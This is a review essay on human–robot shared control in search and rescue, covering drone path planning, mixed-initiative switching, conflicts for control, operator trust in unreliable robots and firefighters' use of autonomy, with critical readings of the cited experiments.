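Searchers looking for a lost hiker often start with a probability map, which divides the area into cells and shows how likely the person is to be in each one. A drone's battery rarely lasts long enough to cover every cell, so the planner looks for the route that covers the most probability in the time available. Lin and Goodrich, in *UAV Intelligent Path Planning for Wilderness Search and Rescue*, assume a drone that crosses a 24-metre cell in two seconds. At that speed, covering an area of 60 by 60 cells, about two square kilometres, would take two hours.

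Their fastest planner always moves the drone to the neighbouring cell with the highest remaining probability of containing the missing person. On its own, this rule keeps the drone in one area too long. Suppose the drone has just searched the most promising part of a hill and has four moves left. To the west are four cells with a probability of 2% each. To the east is one cell with 1%, followed by three with 6% each. The rule sends the drone west, where it covers a total of 8%, although going east would cover 19%.

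To avoid this, the planner also tries the rule on altered maps. It subtracts the same amount from every cell and sets any negative result to zero. If it subtracts 2 percentage points here, the cells on either side of the drone both drop to zero. A tie-breaking rule then considers the wider surroundings and sends the drone east, where it collects 19% on the original map. Lin and Goodrich call this "global warming", because the peaks of probability sink like islands in a rising sea. The planner works out 40 routes, subtracting different amounts, and keeps the one that scores best on the original map.

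In *Sliding Autonomy for UAV Path-Planning* (Lin and Goodrich, 2015), the operator can steer this planner by marking an endpoint on the map, such as the place where a ground team has found a piece of clothing, and using a slider to set how many minutes the drone may take to get there. The screen immediately shows the resulting route. Once the operator approves it, they plan the next stretch from that endpoint, and they repeat this until they have used up the flight time.

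In a one-hour flight, for example, the first endpoint might be 20 cells east and 10 cells north of the start. The direct route takes 30 moves, or one minute. With the slider at two minutes, the drone has 30 moves to spare. It can go at most 15 cells out of its way, because it needs as many moves to get back. With the slider at 20 minutes, it has 570 spare moves, and the planner can use them almost anywhere. At each move, the planner only rules out cells from which the drone could no longer reach the endpoint in time. This setting leaves the operator 40 minutes of the flight to plan.

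This freedom surprised some of the people who tried it. They put the endpoint in one region, but the planner spent most of the time in another because that route collected more probability. Lin and Goodrich describe these cases as a fight between person and software, in which the person could push back only by using the slider.

### Did the operator improve the plan?

Lin and Goodrich tested the method with 26 students, who each planned six one-hour flights in a simulator, using three methods in two scenarios. They had up to five minutes to plan each flight. In the harder scenario, a second map showed the drone's chance of spotting someone, which was 100% over sparse vegetation and 33% over dense vegetation. As a secondary task, the students answered about four simple questions a minute in a chat window.

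The table shows average scores as a percentage of the best score any student achieved in the same scenario. The last three rows are benchmarks that Lin and Goodrich calculated separately.

| Planning method | Score | NASA-TLX | Chat questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student flies the route with arrow keys | 59.4% | 61.5 | 53% |
| Student joins up spirals, rows and lines | 72.8% | 49.2 | 57% |
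| Student guides the planner | 94.6% | 48.9 | 55% |
| Planner alone | 87.2% | – | – |
| Slower software refines planners' routes | about 96.5% | – | – |
| Planner with one endpoint, best of three tries | 99.0% | – | – |

Lin and Goodrich conclude that a person and a planner together do better than either alone, which is true of the planner the students used, chosen for its speed. Alone, it scored 96.1% in the easy scenario and 78.3% in the harder one, and nearly all the students improved on its scores in both. But the slower software did slightly better on average than the students with their planner, and only seven of the 26 students beat it in the harder scenario. Lin and Goodrich acknowledge that better planning algorithms might matter more than interaction.

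The last row of the table suggests that the planner needs very little human guidance. Given a single endpoint, it outscored almost every student, even though most students had given it more guidance. That score is the best that one endpoint can achieve, and a typical operator's choice might score lower. Planners have also kept improving. MIT Technology Review's *AI-directed drones could help find lost hikers faster* reports that a newer one found the missing person 19% of the time, compared with 12% for an existing algorithm and 8% for flying back and forth in rows. The newer planner has not yet been proven in real rescues.

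The best reason for involving a person is that they may know something the map leaves out, but the study could not test this. The students had only the maps, and Lin and Goodrich scored the routes on those same maps. An operator who sent the drone to a promising stream that the map rated poorly would have lost points.

The ratings reasonably support the finding that guiding the planner added no workload. Students rated guiding the planner about as demanding as joining up patterns and much less demanding than flying by hand, which the experimenters had made hectic by squeezing an hour's flight into two minutes. The chat task is weaker evidence, because students missed 54.9% of the questions in both the easy and the harder scenario, even though they rated the harder one 10 points more demanding. It could easily have failed to detect a difference between the planning methods too.

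### Covering ground and spotting victims

On the drone's map, a cell counts as searched once the drone has flown over it. But a ground robot can drive through a room without pointing its camera at a victim behind a sofa, so it may cover the ground well and still miss people.

Wang and Lewis, in *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, compared manual and mixed-initiative control of urban search and rescue (USAR) robots in a simulated damaged building. Fourteen people with no experience of controlling robots each did two 20-minute searches with three wheeled robots, in two arenas with 14 victims each. In the manual condition, they drove the robots directly or gave them points to drive to. In the mixed-initiative condition, the robots explored by themselves and divided up the unexplored areas to avoid searching the same place twice. The operator could redirect a robot or turn its camera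 at any time, and the robot then went back to exploring. Wang and Lewis also ran the robots 16 times in each arena with no operator.

Robots that planned their own exploration covered significantly more ground than manually controlled ones, and they covered about as much without an operator as with one. But people found more victims, with a median of seven in one arena and eight in the other, compared with five for the robots alone. Because the robots could not recognise victims, Wang and Lewis counted a victim as found if it filled at least a ninth of a small camera picture for two seconds. A more generous rule would have raised the robots' score and narrowed the gap.

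People may have found more victims when the robots explored for them, but this is less certain. Wang and Lewis call the advantage marginal, because chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, an earlier paper by Wang, Lewis and Scerri, calls the difference significant, using a test that considers only an improvement and not a decline, which halves the probability to 4.4%. Both papers report the same experiment, so they don't confirm each other.

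Later experiments from the same research community support letting robots plan the search. In *Towards an understanding of the impact of autonomous path planning* (2010), Scerri, Velagapudi and colleagues found that operators did significantly better overall when the robots planned their own paths and the operators watched the video, though the operators' workload did not fall significantly. In *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, Lewis and Sycara also report better target detection with automated path planning, although people often lose situation awareness when they hand work to a machine.

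Wang and Lewis attribute the benefit to the division of work in a search, where the robot can choose the path while the person studies the pictures. In pure navigation, only one of them can steer at a time, so a robot that takes over also removes the person's judgement. Wang and Lewis didn't measure workload, but 11 of the 14 participants felt the robots' autonomy had helped them, and two felt it had made things worse.

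Participants who switched between the robots more often found more victims. Switching may have helped them see more of what the cameras passed, or more skilled people may have switched more often. If frequent switching itself helps, software could improve a search by prompting operators when to switch.

In *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli tested such prompts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using a simulation from the University of Pittsburgh. Forty-eight people, working in pairs, looked for victims with robots that explored by themselves. In one session they had no guidance. In another, a message suggested switching to another robot after they had spent 30 seconds on the same one. In the third, they got the same message, and the software switched them to another robot five seconds later.

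When prompted, people drove the robots by hand in shorter, more frequent bursts than they did without guidance, averaging 21.7 seconds with forced switching and 29.3 seconds with suggestions. But the number of victims found, the number missed and the area explored did not change significantly.

The timing rule was probably too crude to help. In an earlier experiment with similar robots, people had taken about 35 seconds on average to mark a victim after selecting a robot, so a forced switch at 35 seconds would often interrupt someone just as they were finishing. Among operators who each had their own set of robots, the average time between a victim coming into view and being marked was 129 seconds with forced switching, 103 without guidance and 88 with suggestions. The rule also treated every robot alike, whether it was entering an unexplored room or driving through one that the operator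 had already checked. Gao and colleagues suggest taking the robots' locations into account.

### Who should redirect the search?

A search plan has to change when someone finds a clue. In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, Hardin and Goodrich (2009) tested who should make that change, using 200 simulated robots searching a wilderness for five missing people. The robots found objects, and a supervisor had to decide whether each one came from a missing person's backpack. A real clue called for switching from a coarse sweep, with robots 30 metres apart, to a fine one, with robots 6 metres apart.

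With robot-initiative switching, the robots chose their own search areas, and some began a fine sweep whenever the supervisor confirmed a clue. With human-initiative switching, the supervisor assigned the areas and made the changes. Under mixed initiative, the supervisor could redirect any robot while the rest continued on their own.

In the first experiment, with 12 people, the three arrangements did not differ significantly in how many missing people they found. Hardin and Goodrich then slowed the robots and halved their chance of noticing an object in the ground they scanned, to make human guidance matter more. In this second experiment, with 18 people, those who could direct the robots found more missing people than the robots did alone. The robots alone covered almost 90% of the ground but spread their effort too evenly. With mixed initiative they covered 63%, because supervisors concentrated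 them where a missing person was likely to be.

Supervisors found no more people with mixed initiative than with human-initiative switching, but mixed initiative made their job easier. When only the supervisor could assign new areas, the robots stood idle 18% of the time, and the supervisor took about two thirds longer to classify each object. Supervisors also often sent distant robots when others were closer, so it would probably help to let the person choose the place and the software choose the robots.

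Hardin and Goodrich drew two requirements from these results. Robots must be able to make progress in most situations without waiting for a person, and the screen must help the operator quickly understand and change what several robots are doing. The idle robots support the first requirement, but the experiment made progress easy because the simulated robots moved at the same speed over any terrain. The second is plausible but untested, because everyone used the same kind of screen. Hardin and Goodrich also concluded that the person and the robots must be good at different things.

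Hong, Igharoro and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human-Robot Teams for Learning-Based Semi-autonomous Control*, trained a controller to decide when a robot should ask its operator for help. The controller uses reinforcement learning and breaks the mission into smaller tasks, such as choosing an area, exploring it, identifying victims and getting past obstacles. It can also choose to ask for help, but is meant to do so only when a robot is stuck or the software is uncertain whether it has found a victim.

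In training, a necessary request earns 10 points and an unnecessary one costs 10. If p is the chance that help is needed, the expected reward for asking is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Based on this reward alone, asking is worthwhile when help is more likely needed than not. That threshold seems too high when the robot may have found a victim, because missing a person is far worse than taking a few seconds of the operator's time. If the penalty for an unnecessary request were only 2 points, asking would be worthwhile whenever the probability that help is needed exceeded one in six. The actual controller also accounts for later rewards and penalties, such as 15 points for entering an unvisited region and a loss of 20 for a collision, so its threshold may be different.

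Twenty-one engineering students tried the controller in simulated rubble and also drove the robots entirely by hand. With five robots, students using the controller explored the whole area and found all the victims in 101 seconds on average. Driving by hand, they explored 93% of the area and found 98% of the victims in 319 seconds. They rated working with the controller as less stressful (1.9 out of 5, compared with 3.1).

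The controller mostly saved time, since people driving by hand missed very few victims. Any software that kept all five robots moving would save much of that time, because a person could drive only one at a time. The students driving by hand also lacked the map showing which rubble the robots could climb. Hong and colleagues measured the share of time people spent controlling robots, which doesn't show whether the controller's requests for help came at the right moments. The software recognised victims by their skin, so it might miss someone covered in dust.

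### Robots that get stuck

These studies suggest giving software the routine part of the search: covering the ground, choosing routes and deciding which robot is closest. The operator would set priorities, check possible victims and redirect the robots when a clue turns up. This division frees the operator only while the robots keep moving, and in most of the simulations little could stop them. Lin and Goodrich's drone, for example, flew at a constant speed with nothing in its way.

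In a separate test with a single robot in heavily cluttered terrain, Hong and colleagues found that the benefit of handing over exploration depended on the software used. Their learned controller explored all of the terrain, while people driving by hand explored 44%. An older autonomous method explored only 24%, because the robot got trapped in corners and rubble.

If a robot works for ten minutes between problems and the operator takes a minute to solve each one, helping it takes up 9% of the operator's time. On ground that stops the robot after every two minutes of work, the share rises to a third. The operator can't study the pictures while helping a robot, and several stuck robots would soon leave no time for the search.

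*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence from real robots. Two expert operators did 12 half-hour runs at an outdoor test site in Brisbane, with three or four tracked and four-legged robots looking for 16 objects, including a mannequin. In half the runs, the operator could direct the robots, mostly by marking areas or tasks as priorities and occasionally by driving them. In the other half, the robots chose where to go. The operator checked possible finds in every run, because the detectors gave many false alarms.

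The teams found 90 of the 96 objects when operators directed the robots and 81 when operators only checked finds. They also covered about 11% more ground under the operators' direction. Some of the nine extra objects may have come from a difference in the rules, because only operators who were directing the robots could correct an object that had been wrongly identified or located.

The two arrangements scored about the same in routine conditions, but the operator's direction mattered more when something went wrong. In one run, an added obstacle left only a narrow gap, and the robots working alone had trouble reaching the area beyond it. In the matching run, the operator intervened and got them through. A simulation without such obstacles would leave out much of what the operator contributes.

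The operators also rated the runs in which they directed the robots as significantly more demanding, both mentally and physically. In those runs they took 1 minute 43 seconds on average to look at a possible find, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when the robots planned for themselves. Practice may explain some of this difference, because the autonomous run came second in every session, but a victim might wait longer for attention while the operator is planning.

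The Brisbane site was also easy to search. In four earlier one-hour runs in natural caves, the same team's robots and operators found only 16 of 44 objects.

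## What happens when the robot acts against the operator's intention?

Software that can take over the driving relies on an assumption about where the operator is going. If the assumption is wrong, the robot may drive away from something the operator meant to finish. The operator then takes back control, and the software may take it away again. Chiou and colleagues call this a conflict for control, and encountered it when they moved their mixed-initiative switcher from the simulated maze to a real robot in a building.

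### A mock search in an office building

The experiment took place in the University of Birmingham's computer science building, at weekends and out of hours so that nobody would walk through it. Twelve people drove a wheeled robot from a separate location, using its camera picture and a map. The course covered about 100 square metres of corridor, offices and open space, and they had to visit three search areas in a fixed order and return to the start. Each area contained a stuffed animal, either a meerkat representing a living victim or a teddy bear representing a dead one, and a sign warning of radiation, flammable material or a biological hazard.

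The victim and the hazard were both visible from the centre of each area, so the operators only had to drive there, look around and remember what they saw. As a secondary task, they sketched the victim, the hazard and the robot's route on a paper floor plan each time they left an area. Rescue teams ask real operators for similar information. The experimenters told the operators to prioritise the sketch over the driving.

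Shiny surfaces in the building disturbed the robot's laser, and a weak Wi-Fi signal in one office delayed the commands and the pictures. The experimenters also added a box that narrowed the entrance to one office and did not appear on the robot's map.

Everyone did one run with each kind of control, and the order varied between people.

| Average per run | Joystick only | Operator switches | Either switches |
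|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 366.3 | 327.9 | 349.5 |
| Collisions | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Time for all sketches (seconds) | 60.3 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| Errors in the sketches | 1.42 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| NASA-TLX (lower is easier) | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches | none | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Switches started by the robot | none | none | 3.4 |

Only human-initiative switching was significantly faster than teleoperation, by 38 seconds or about 10%. Mixed-initiative switching fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. Workload followed the same order. People found human-initiative switching significantly easier than teleoperation, while mixed-initiative switching was easier by a borderline significant margin. The sketches took about the same time and contained about the same number of errors in all three conditions.

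Twelve people are too few to tell from a 22-second difference whether letting the robot switch made things worse. But these results remove much of the support for the earlier finding that mixed-initiative switching was faster. Practice had favoured the mixed runs in the simulated maze, and rotating the order here removed that advantage.

The average number of switches rose significantly, from 9.1 when only the operators could switch to 15.1 when the robot could too. The robot made 3.4 of the 15.1 and the operators made the other 11.7, 2.6 more than when only they could switch. Operators would produce this increase if they reversed about three quarters of the robot's switches and otherwise behaved as before. The averages can't prove that they did, because the robot probably made some switches that the operators would otherwise have made themselves.

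### How a conflict unfolds

Some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read its lettering or to get better light on it. Given the switcher's rules, a detour like this would go roughly as follows:

1. The destination on the map is the centre of an office. On the way there, the operator notices a sign, can't make it out, and steers towards it.
2. The switcher compares the robot's speed with that of an ideal driver heading for the centre of the office. The operator slows down near the sign, and within a few seconds the difference counts as large.
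3. An alarm sounds, a synthetic voice announces the autonomous mode, and the robot turns back towards the centre. The sign may leave the camera picture.
4. The operator presses the button to take control back and steers towards the sign again.
5. For a couple of seconds, the switcher can't start another switch. If the operator is still looking at the sign after that, the difference builds up again and the robot takes over a second time.

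The whole system, including the switcher, worked as intended here, but the operator had changed the destination without updating the software. The switcher's rule against switching while the robot reverses doesn't help an operator who is driving forwards slowly to look at something, because a neglected robot can produce the same speed error.

Chiou and colleagues think these conflicts last several seconds, so the pause after each switch is too short to prevent them. A longer pause would let more operators finish what they were doing. It would also leave the robot idle for longer if an operator took control back and was then distracted.

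The box in the doorway caused a different kind of conflict. The map didn't show it, so the switcher compared the robot's progress with normal driving speed through the entrance and registered poor progress when operators had to squeeze past. It then handed control to navigation software that was also slow in that gap or got stuck there. The operator and the robot were heading for the same place, and the conflict arose because the software handled the gap no better than the operator did.

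Many participants generally trusted the switcher because some of its switches made sense to them, but they felt that it restricted their driving and sometimes found it intrusive. Others thought it was unnecessary because they could easily press the button themselves.

Operators have many more reasons to leave the planned route when searching for victims than they had in the simulated maze. For example, an operator who notices a shape under a table will want to drive over and look. The Birmingham building was still an easy case because everything was visible from the middle of the room. A switcher that rewards only progress along the route would probably cause more conflicts in a search where people have to look behind and under things.

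### Did the conflicts slow people down?

In the mixed-initiative runs, people took longer when the robot started more of the switches (a correlation of 0.68). Chiou and colleagues suggest that the conflicts may have slowed people down, or that the switcher may have intervened more often for people who were driving badly and would have been slow anyway.

That correlation and the published spread of the two measures imply that each additional switch by the robot went with a run about 13 seconds longer. If the switches caused all of that extra time, an average run, with 3.4 of them, would have lost 46 seconds. But mixed-initiative runs were only 22 seconds slower than human-initiative ones. The switcher may have saved about 24 seconds elsewhere, for example by moving a neglected robot, or part of the correlation may come from weaker drivers getting more help. With 12 people, the true correlation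 could be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.9, so the 13-second figure is very uncertain.

The extra time for switches in longer runs can explain little of the correlation, because run times varied much less than the number of switches the robot made. The standard deviation was about 10% of the average for run times and over 50% for the robot's switches.

Everyone also drove with human-initiative switching, so a better test would subtract each person's time in that run from their mixed-initiative time. This would remove most of the differences in skill between people. If the people with the most robot-started switches had slowed down the most by this measure, the conflicts would be the likelier cause.

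### Not knowing why the robot moves, or won't

An operator and a robot can compete for control even when they have the same goal. The Idaho robot had a "get-unstuck" behaviour that started automatically in shared mode. In a preliminary experiment, most participants felt a high level of control, but some reported that the robot's initiative confused them. Bruemmer and colleagues reviewed the video and found that when this behaviour started automatically, it could lead to confusion and "a fight for control between robot and human".

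The operator presumably wanted the robot to get free too. But an operator who doesn't know that an escape manoeuvre has begun sees only a robot moving without a command, and naturally pushes the joystick. Bruemmer and colleagues changed the software so that the robot asks for permission first. The later experiments with the public did not compare the old and new versions, so they don't show how much asking helped.

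A robot that refuses to move can be just as confusing. In 2002, the Idaho team entered the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) rescue competition with a robot that could reject commands its software classified as dangerous to the robot or its surroundings. According to Bruemmer and colleagues, it would also refuse a task if it had too little power or its sensors weren't good enough to do it safely.

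The robot could stand still for several reasons, some of which would not have been visible in the camera picture. Infrared sensors under its body pointed at the floor ahead to keep it from driving off a stair landing. Others detected objects within nine inches of its top. The resistance limit or a lost radio link could also stop it.

The reasons appeared in different places on the screen. Red ovals marked obstacles, and arcs beside the wheels showed resistance. Written messages appeared in a box in the camera window, and the state of the radio link was shown at the bottom of another window. An operator whose joystick had no effect had to know where to look and remember the current mode. A robot that doesn't respond in tele mode has probably lost its radio link, but in safe mode there may just be a chair in the way. An operator who is wrong about the mode will therefore look for the wrong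 fault.

Operators at the competition also struggled to navigate because they didn't understand the robot's position or perspective, according to an analysis by Yanco, Drury and Scholtz that Bruemmer and colleagues describe. The Idaho team's operators found it hard to remember where the robot was. The team considered their greatest hindrance to be its mapping software, which was not yet working with the rest of the system. An operator who doesn't know where the robot is can't easily judge whether a refusal is sensible.

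Even so, the team's most successful runs were mainly in shared mode. A robot that steers itself therefore doesn't have to constantly conflict with its operator, at least if the operator can redirect it without first taking back control.

### Trust in a robot that makes mistakes

Operators who trust the robot too little will take back control even when the robot was right to take over, and those who trust it too much will let it keep driving when it is wrong. Researchers have therefore tested how trust changes when a robot starts making mistakes.

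Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people drive a real robot through a slalom course. A secondary task kept them so busy that they needed the autonomous mode to finish in time, but they could also switch to a shared mode. The autonomous mode became unreliable at places the experimenters had chosen in advance, and the robot took wrong turns. After each error, a recorded message gave the number of wrong turns so far and the penalties for them.

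Drops in the robot's reliability changed how much people trusted it, and how often and when they switched modes. But in a statistical analysis, trust depended more on people's own actions than on the robot's performance. People may overlook the robot's wrong turns when they feel the run is going well, and blame the robot when they are struggling.

In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues used data from the same experiment to look for signs that a robot could use to detect a loss of trust. They examined the runs in which reliability dropped.

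| When reliability dropped | All switches | Switches after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 125 | 11 (8.8%) |
| In the middle | 181 | 17 (9.4%) |
| Late in the run | 94 | 11 (11.7%) |

Only 39 of the 400 switches followed a warning. People evidently had many other reasons to switch, as they did in the Birmingham experiments, so a robot that interpreted every switch as a judgment of its driving would usually be wrong.

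Among people who switched after a warning, those who had already received more warnings took longer to react to the latest one. They also trusted the robot less but used the autonomous mode more. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people who face repeated failures can't tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settle for the easier way of driving.

The last finding has a simpler explanation. The robot's unreliable stretches affected only the autonomous mode, so people who used that mode more would hear more warnings. The warning count also reset whenever someone switched modes, so anyone who stayed in one mode for a long time would build up a higher count. The correlation (0.42) may therefore be weak evidence of how warnings affect people's choice of mode. The slower reactions are more worrying for rescue work because they fit the common experience that people start to ignore an alarm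 that keeps sounding.

Gabrecht (2016), in *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue*, studied these questions with simulated searches and spent time with British rescue teams. In her experiments, the robot's reliability affected trust, workload and the team's performance more than anything else she varied. When the task was more complex, people relied on the robot to find more of the targets and missed more of its errors.

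Some participants couldn't distinguish a more reliable robot from a less reliable one, possibly because they had not noticed all its mistakes. This may help reconcile Gabrecht's results with those of Desai and colleagues, because errors that nobody notices can still affect the result of a search but can't affect trust.

Only a robot with an average reliability of 97% significantly improved the team's performance and shortened the search compared with fully manual operation. Gabrecht wrote in 2016 that no real robot was that reliable. The benefit of the less reliable robots was too small to establish, which doesn't mean that they did harm. Dragan and Srinivasa's robot arm could save time even with more frequent errors, so 97% is not a general requirement. The tolerable error rate depends on how serious a mistake is and how quickly the operator notices it.

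### Asking before taking over

The Idaho team had the robot ask the operator first. This would also have prevented the conflict at the hazard sign, because the operator would have refused the switch and kept looking. But answering takes time, so asking is not always worthwhile.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how people work with autonomous software, describes models that calculate whether missing information is worth the cost of a question. The reasoning is easy to apply to a switcher. Let p be the chance that the operator would welcome a takeover. The robot has three options, and each has an expected cost in time:

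- taking over without asking costs (1 − p) · c, where c is the time lost in a conflict
- leaving control alone costs p · w, where w is the time the robot would waste without help
- asking costs q, the time the operator needs to read and answer the question

If a conflict wastes 13 seconds, an idle robot wastes 30 seconds, and a question takes 3 seconds, the robot should ask when p is between 10% and 77%. It should leave control unchanged below that range and take over above it.

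If the operator is busy sketching a floor plan and the question would take 10 seconds, asking is never the best choice, and the robot should take over when p is above 30% and otherwise do nothing. The numbers are illustrative, and time is not the only consideration, but they show why always asking would work better for an operator who is driving than for one who is busy with something else.

The calculation also assumes that the robot can estimate p. Kaniarasu and colleagues' data suggest that a robot that asks too often may train its operator to ignore the questions.

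### Explaining the switch

Chiou and colleagues suggest that operators would accept a switch more readily if they knew why it happened. Their alarm and synthetic voice announced the new mode but not the reason for the change. An operator at the hazard sign who heard "slow progress towards office B" would at least know that the robot was still working towards the old destination, and could then set a new one.

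Experiments give only modest support for having robots explain themselves. In Gabrecht's studies, people rated a robot that explained itself as clearer, more competent and more efficient than one that gave short messages, and they thought it malfunctioned less. They also rated a more transparent robot as more trustworthy. But neither explanations nor transparency improved the team's performance or reduced its workload. People may like an explanation but be unable to use it during a search.

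Feedback about how well the robot is working has a clearer effect on who drives. Yanco, in *Designing Robots for Humans*, summarises a 2013 experiment by Desai and others in which such feedback led people to divide the driving between themselves and the robot more sensibly. It also increased their workload and how often they switched control, but did not change their trust. According to the project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, status feedback improved trust and also added to the workload, though the report may refer to other experiments from the same project.

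The project report also found that people trusted the robot more when they had less situation awareness, so an increase in trust is not always a good result. Explanations should help operators recognise when the robot is wrong, even if operators then trust it less.

Yanco advises giving feedback only when the robot is failing. This would limit the extra work, provided the robot can detect its own failures. The switcher at Birmingham could not have detected its failure at the hazard sign, because by its own measure it was correcting a mistake.

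People also differ in how much they want to know. *Robot Health Indicator* (2023) tested an on-screen cue that shows the operator when the robot is in difficulty, at three levels of detail. The robot's condition is scored as a number, and a score under 0.7 counts as unhealthy. All eight participants understood that the cue was meant to help or alert them. For deciding when to change the level of autonomy, four preferred the least detailed version, and the other four rated the most detailed one highest, alone or tied with the least detailed. For understanding why a change might be necessary, six liked the most detailed version at least as much as the simpler ones.

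This suggests that a simple signal could alert the operator to a problem, with the reason available on request, although eight participants are too few to establish this. Participants with experience of robots seemed to prefer more detail, so a display designed for students may not suit trained crews.

### Inferring what the operator wants

A switcher that recognised the operator's new destination would not need to interfere at the hazard sign. The group's later switcher, which estimates the operator's aim as well as their attention, has the best experimental support of the more elaborate remedies. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* reports that in the simulated test with 13 people, conflicts for control fell from an average of 9.92 per participant with the original switcher to 4.77 with the later one. Average collisions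 fell from 1.23 to 0.23 per participant, or from 16 to three in total.

Conflicts became half as frequent, but the runs were not significantly shorter. If each avoided conflict had saved 13 seconds, people would have finished more than a minute earlier, and even a small experiment would probably have detected that. A typical conflict may therefore delay people less than the correlation in the Birmingham building suggests. The drop in collisions could be the more important benefit, because neither the operator nor the robot is properly in charge of a manoeuvre when control switches partway through.

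The test also can't show whether the estimate of intent or the check on attention helped. Inferring intent is hardest when it would be most useful. A robot can guess which of two known rooms the operator is heading for, but it has no record of a sign or a shape under a table that the operator has just noticed.

Joystick movement might be a simpler clue. If the switcher never took control from someone who was steering, it would still take over when an operator put the joystick down to sketch. It would no longer interrupt anyone driving towards a sign, though it might still do so once they stopped to read it. It would also never relieve someone who was steering badly, such as an operator scraping past the box in the doorway, although the robot was no better at driving there.

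### Negotiating, or leaving the switch to the operator

*A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* describes a negotiated handover of control, which has an advantage over a simple request for permission because the outcome can depend on how much is at stake. Chiou and colleagues had earlier suggested borrowing the idea from research on evasive manoeuvres in self-driving cars.

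However, negotiation needs some measure of urgency for both the operator and the robot, and the robot's measure comes from the same model that misjudged the situation. If the model wrongly indicated that the robot was making no useful progress, the robot would negotiate for the wrong action. A fair test would compare negotiation with a yes-or-no question and record how long operators spend on each.

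The operator could instead settle some of these disputes before the mission. Shekhar and colleagues base their framework on Pilot Authorization and Control of Tasks, an approach from aviation in which the pilot decides how much authority the automation has over each task. A rescue operator might let the robot take over in corridors but not inside a room that still needs searching. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* argues that people should be able to restrict what software may do without specifying every action, and that those limits should hold even as the software gains autonomy. Rules like these would have prevented the conflict at the hazard sign without guessing about intent. However, such rules only work where the operator can foresee the situation, and each added rule gives the operator more to remember about the current mode.

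The simplest remedy is to let only the operator switch who has control. In the Birmingham building, this arrangement was the fastest, the easiest for people to use, and the only one clearly better than the joystick alone. It also prevents conflicts over control, because the robot never takes control on its own. The experiment on practice effects found no advantage for mixed-initiative switching that would outweigh these benefits.

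The weakness of letting the operator decide when to switch modes is that the operator may forget the robot or be unable to respond. An alert could help in some cases of forgetting and still leave the decision to the operator. But an alert doesn't guarantee a response. In Kaniarasu and colleagues' data, only about a tenth of the switches followed a warning, and people who had received many earlier warnings reacted more slowly.

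A designer could limit robot-initiated switching to cases where the operator is unable to act, such as when the radio link breaks or nobody has touched the joystick for a long time. Conflict is unlikely in these cases because the operator isn't giving commands for the robot to override. Designers would still need to test how long the robot should wait before switching, since an operator studying a possible victim may leave the joystick alone for a minute or more.

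## Do rescue crews use the autonomy they are given?

In most experiments on shared control, the experimenters decide which modes participants use and make sure they have practised with them, but a fire crew at a disaster site can ignore the robot's autonomous functions. In the best-documented field exercise, most firefighters who had such functions soon went back to driving by hand.

### Five metres into a tunnel

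In January 2011, firefighters in Dortmund explored a mock tunnel accident with a teleoperated robot. The exercise was part of NIFTi, a four-year EU-funded project in which researchers developed rescue robots with the Italian national fire corps and the Dortmund fire brigade. The firefighters spent about half of the mission driving and about a sixth looking for a way through, which left only a third for everything else, including the search. The researchers therefore gave the next robot several levels of autonomy.

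Firefighters tried that robot in December 2011 at a training site in Montelibretti, Italy. Debris, pallets, barrels, wrecked vehicles and smoke filled a stretch of tunnel 25 metres long and 10 metres wide. The operator sat in a command post with a mission commander and had 40 minutes to assess the situation. A second firefighter flew a drone. The operator could drive the robot with an on-screen control, give it spoken commands such as "go left", or pick a point for it to drive to on its own. A hidden person interpreted the spoken commands, so errors in speech recognition can't explain the results.

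In *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*, Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues report that every operator started with a high level of autonomy and took back control about five metres into the tunnel. In *Usage of Autonomy Features in USAR Human-Robot Teams*, Larochelle, Kruijff and van Diggelen (2013) found that operators drove three times more by hand than with any level of autonomy.

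*Measuring User Behavior in a Complex USAR Team Evaluation*, by Smets, Neerincx and Looije, gives the most detailed figures and very likely describes the same exercise. Six firefighters completed it, three with only teleoperation and three who could also use the autonomous functions. The paper gives durations on a scale from 0 to 1, interpreted in the table as shares of the run.

| Firefighter | Driving by hand | Spoken commands | Driving to a marked point | Collisions an observer counted | Collisions the operator reported |
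|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (teleoperation only) | 65% | – | – | 10 | 4 |
| 2 (teleoperation only) | 82% | – | – | 7 | 3 |
| 3 (teleoperation only) | 62% | – | – | 5 | 2 |
| 4 (with autonomy) | 29% | 31% | 2% | 6 | 0 |
| 5 (with autonomy) | 78% | 8% | 1% | 19 | "many" |
| 6 (with autonomy) | 73% | 0% | 8% | 17 | 4 |

The three people with autonomy drove by hand for 3.6 times as long as they used the other two methods, which is close to Larochelle and colleagues' figure. But one person who liked to steer by voice accounted for most of the remaining time, and telling the robot to go left is still a way of steering it. Driving to a marked point took up less than 4% of the average run, or little more than a minute of a 35-minute mission. The share of delegated driving may be somewhat higher, because operators could also name a destination aloud.

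Operators stopped using the marked points even though they found them easier than driving by hand. On a scale from 1 (no effort) to 5 (a lot), they rated driving by hand at 3.3 and driving to a marked point at 2.0. They may have used the marked points mainly on the easy first stretch, which would have lowered that second rating.

The group with autonomy had 42 collisions, compared with 22 for the group without it. Smets and colleagues link the high counts of firefighters 5 and 6 to their heavy use of manual driving, but this can't be the whole explanation, because firefighter 2 drove manually even more and had only seven collisions. With three people in each group, the difference could be due to skill. Operators who take over partway through an obstacle may also have a poorer idea of where the robot is than those who have driven it all along.

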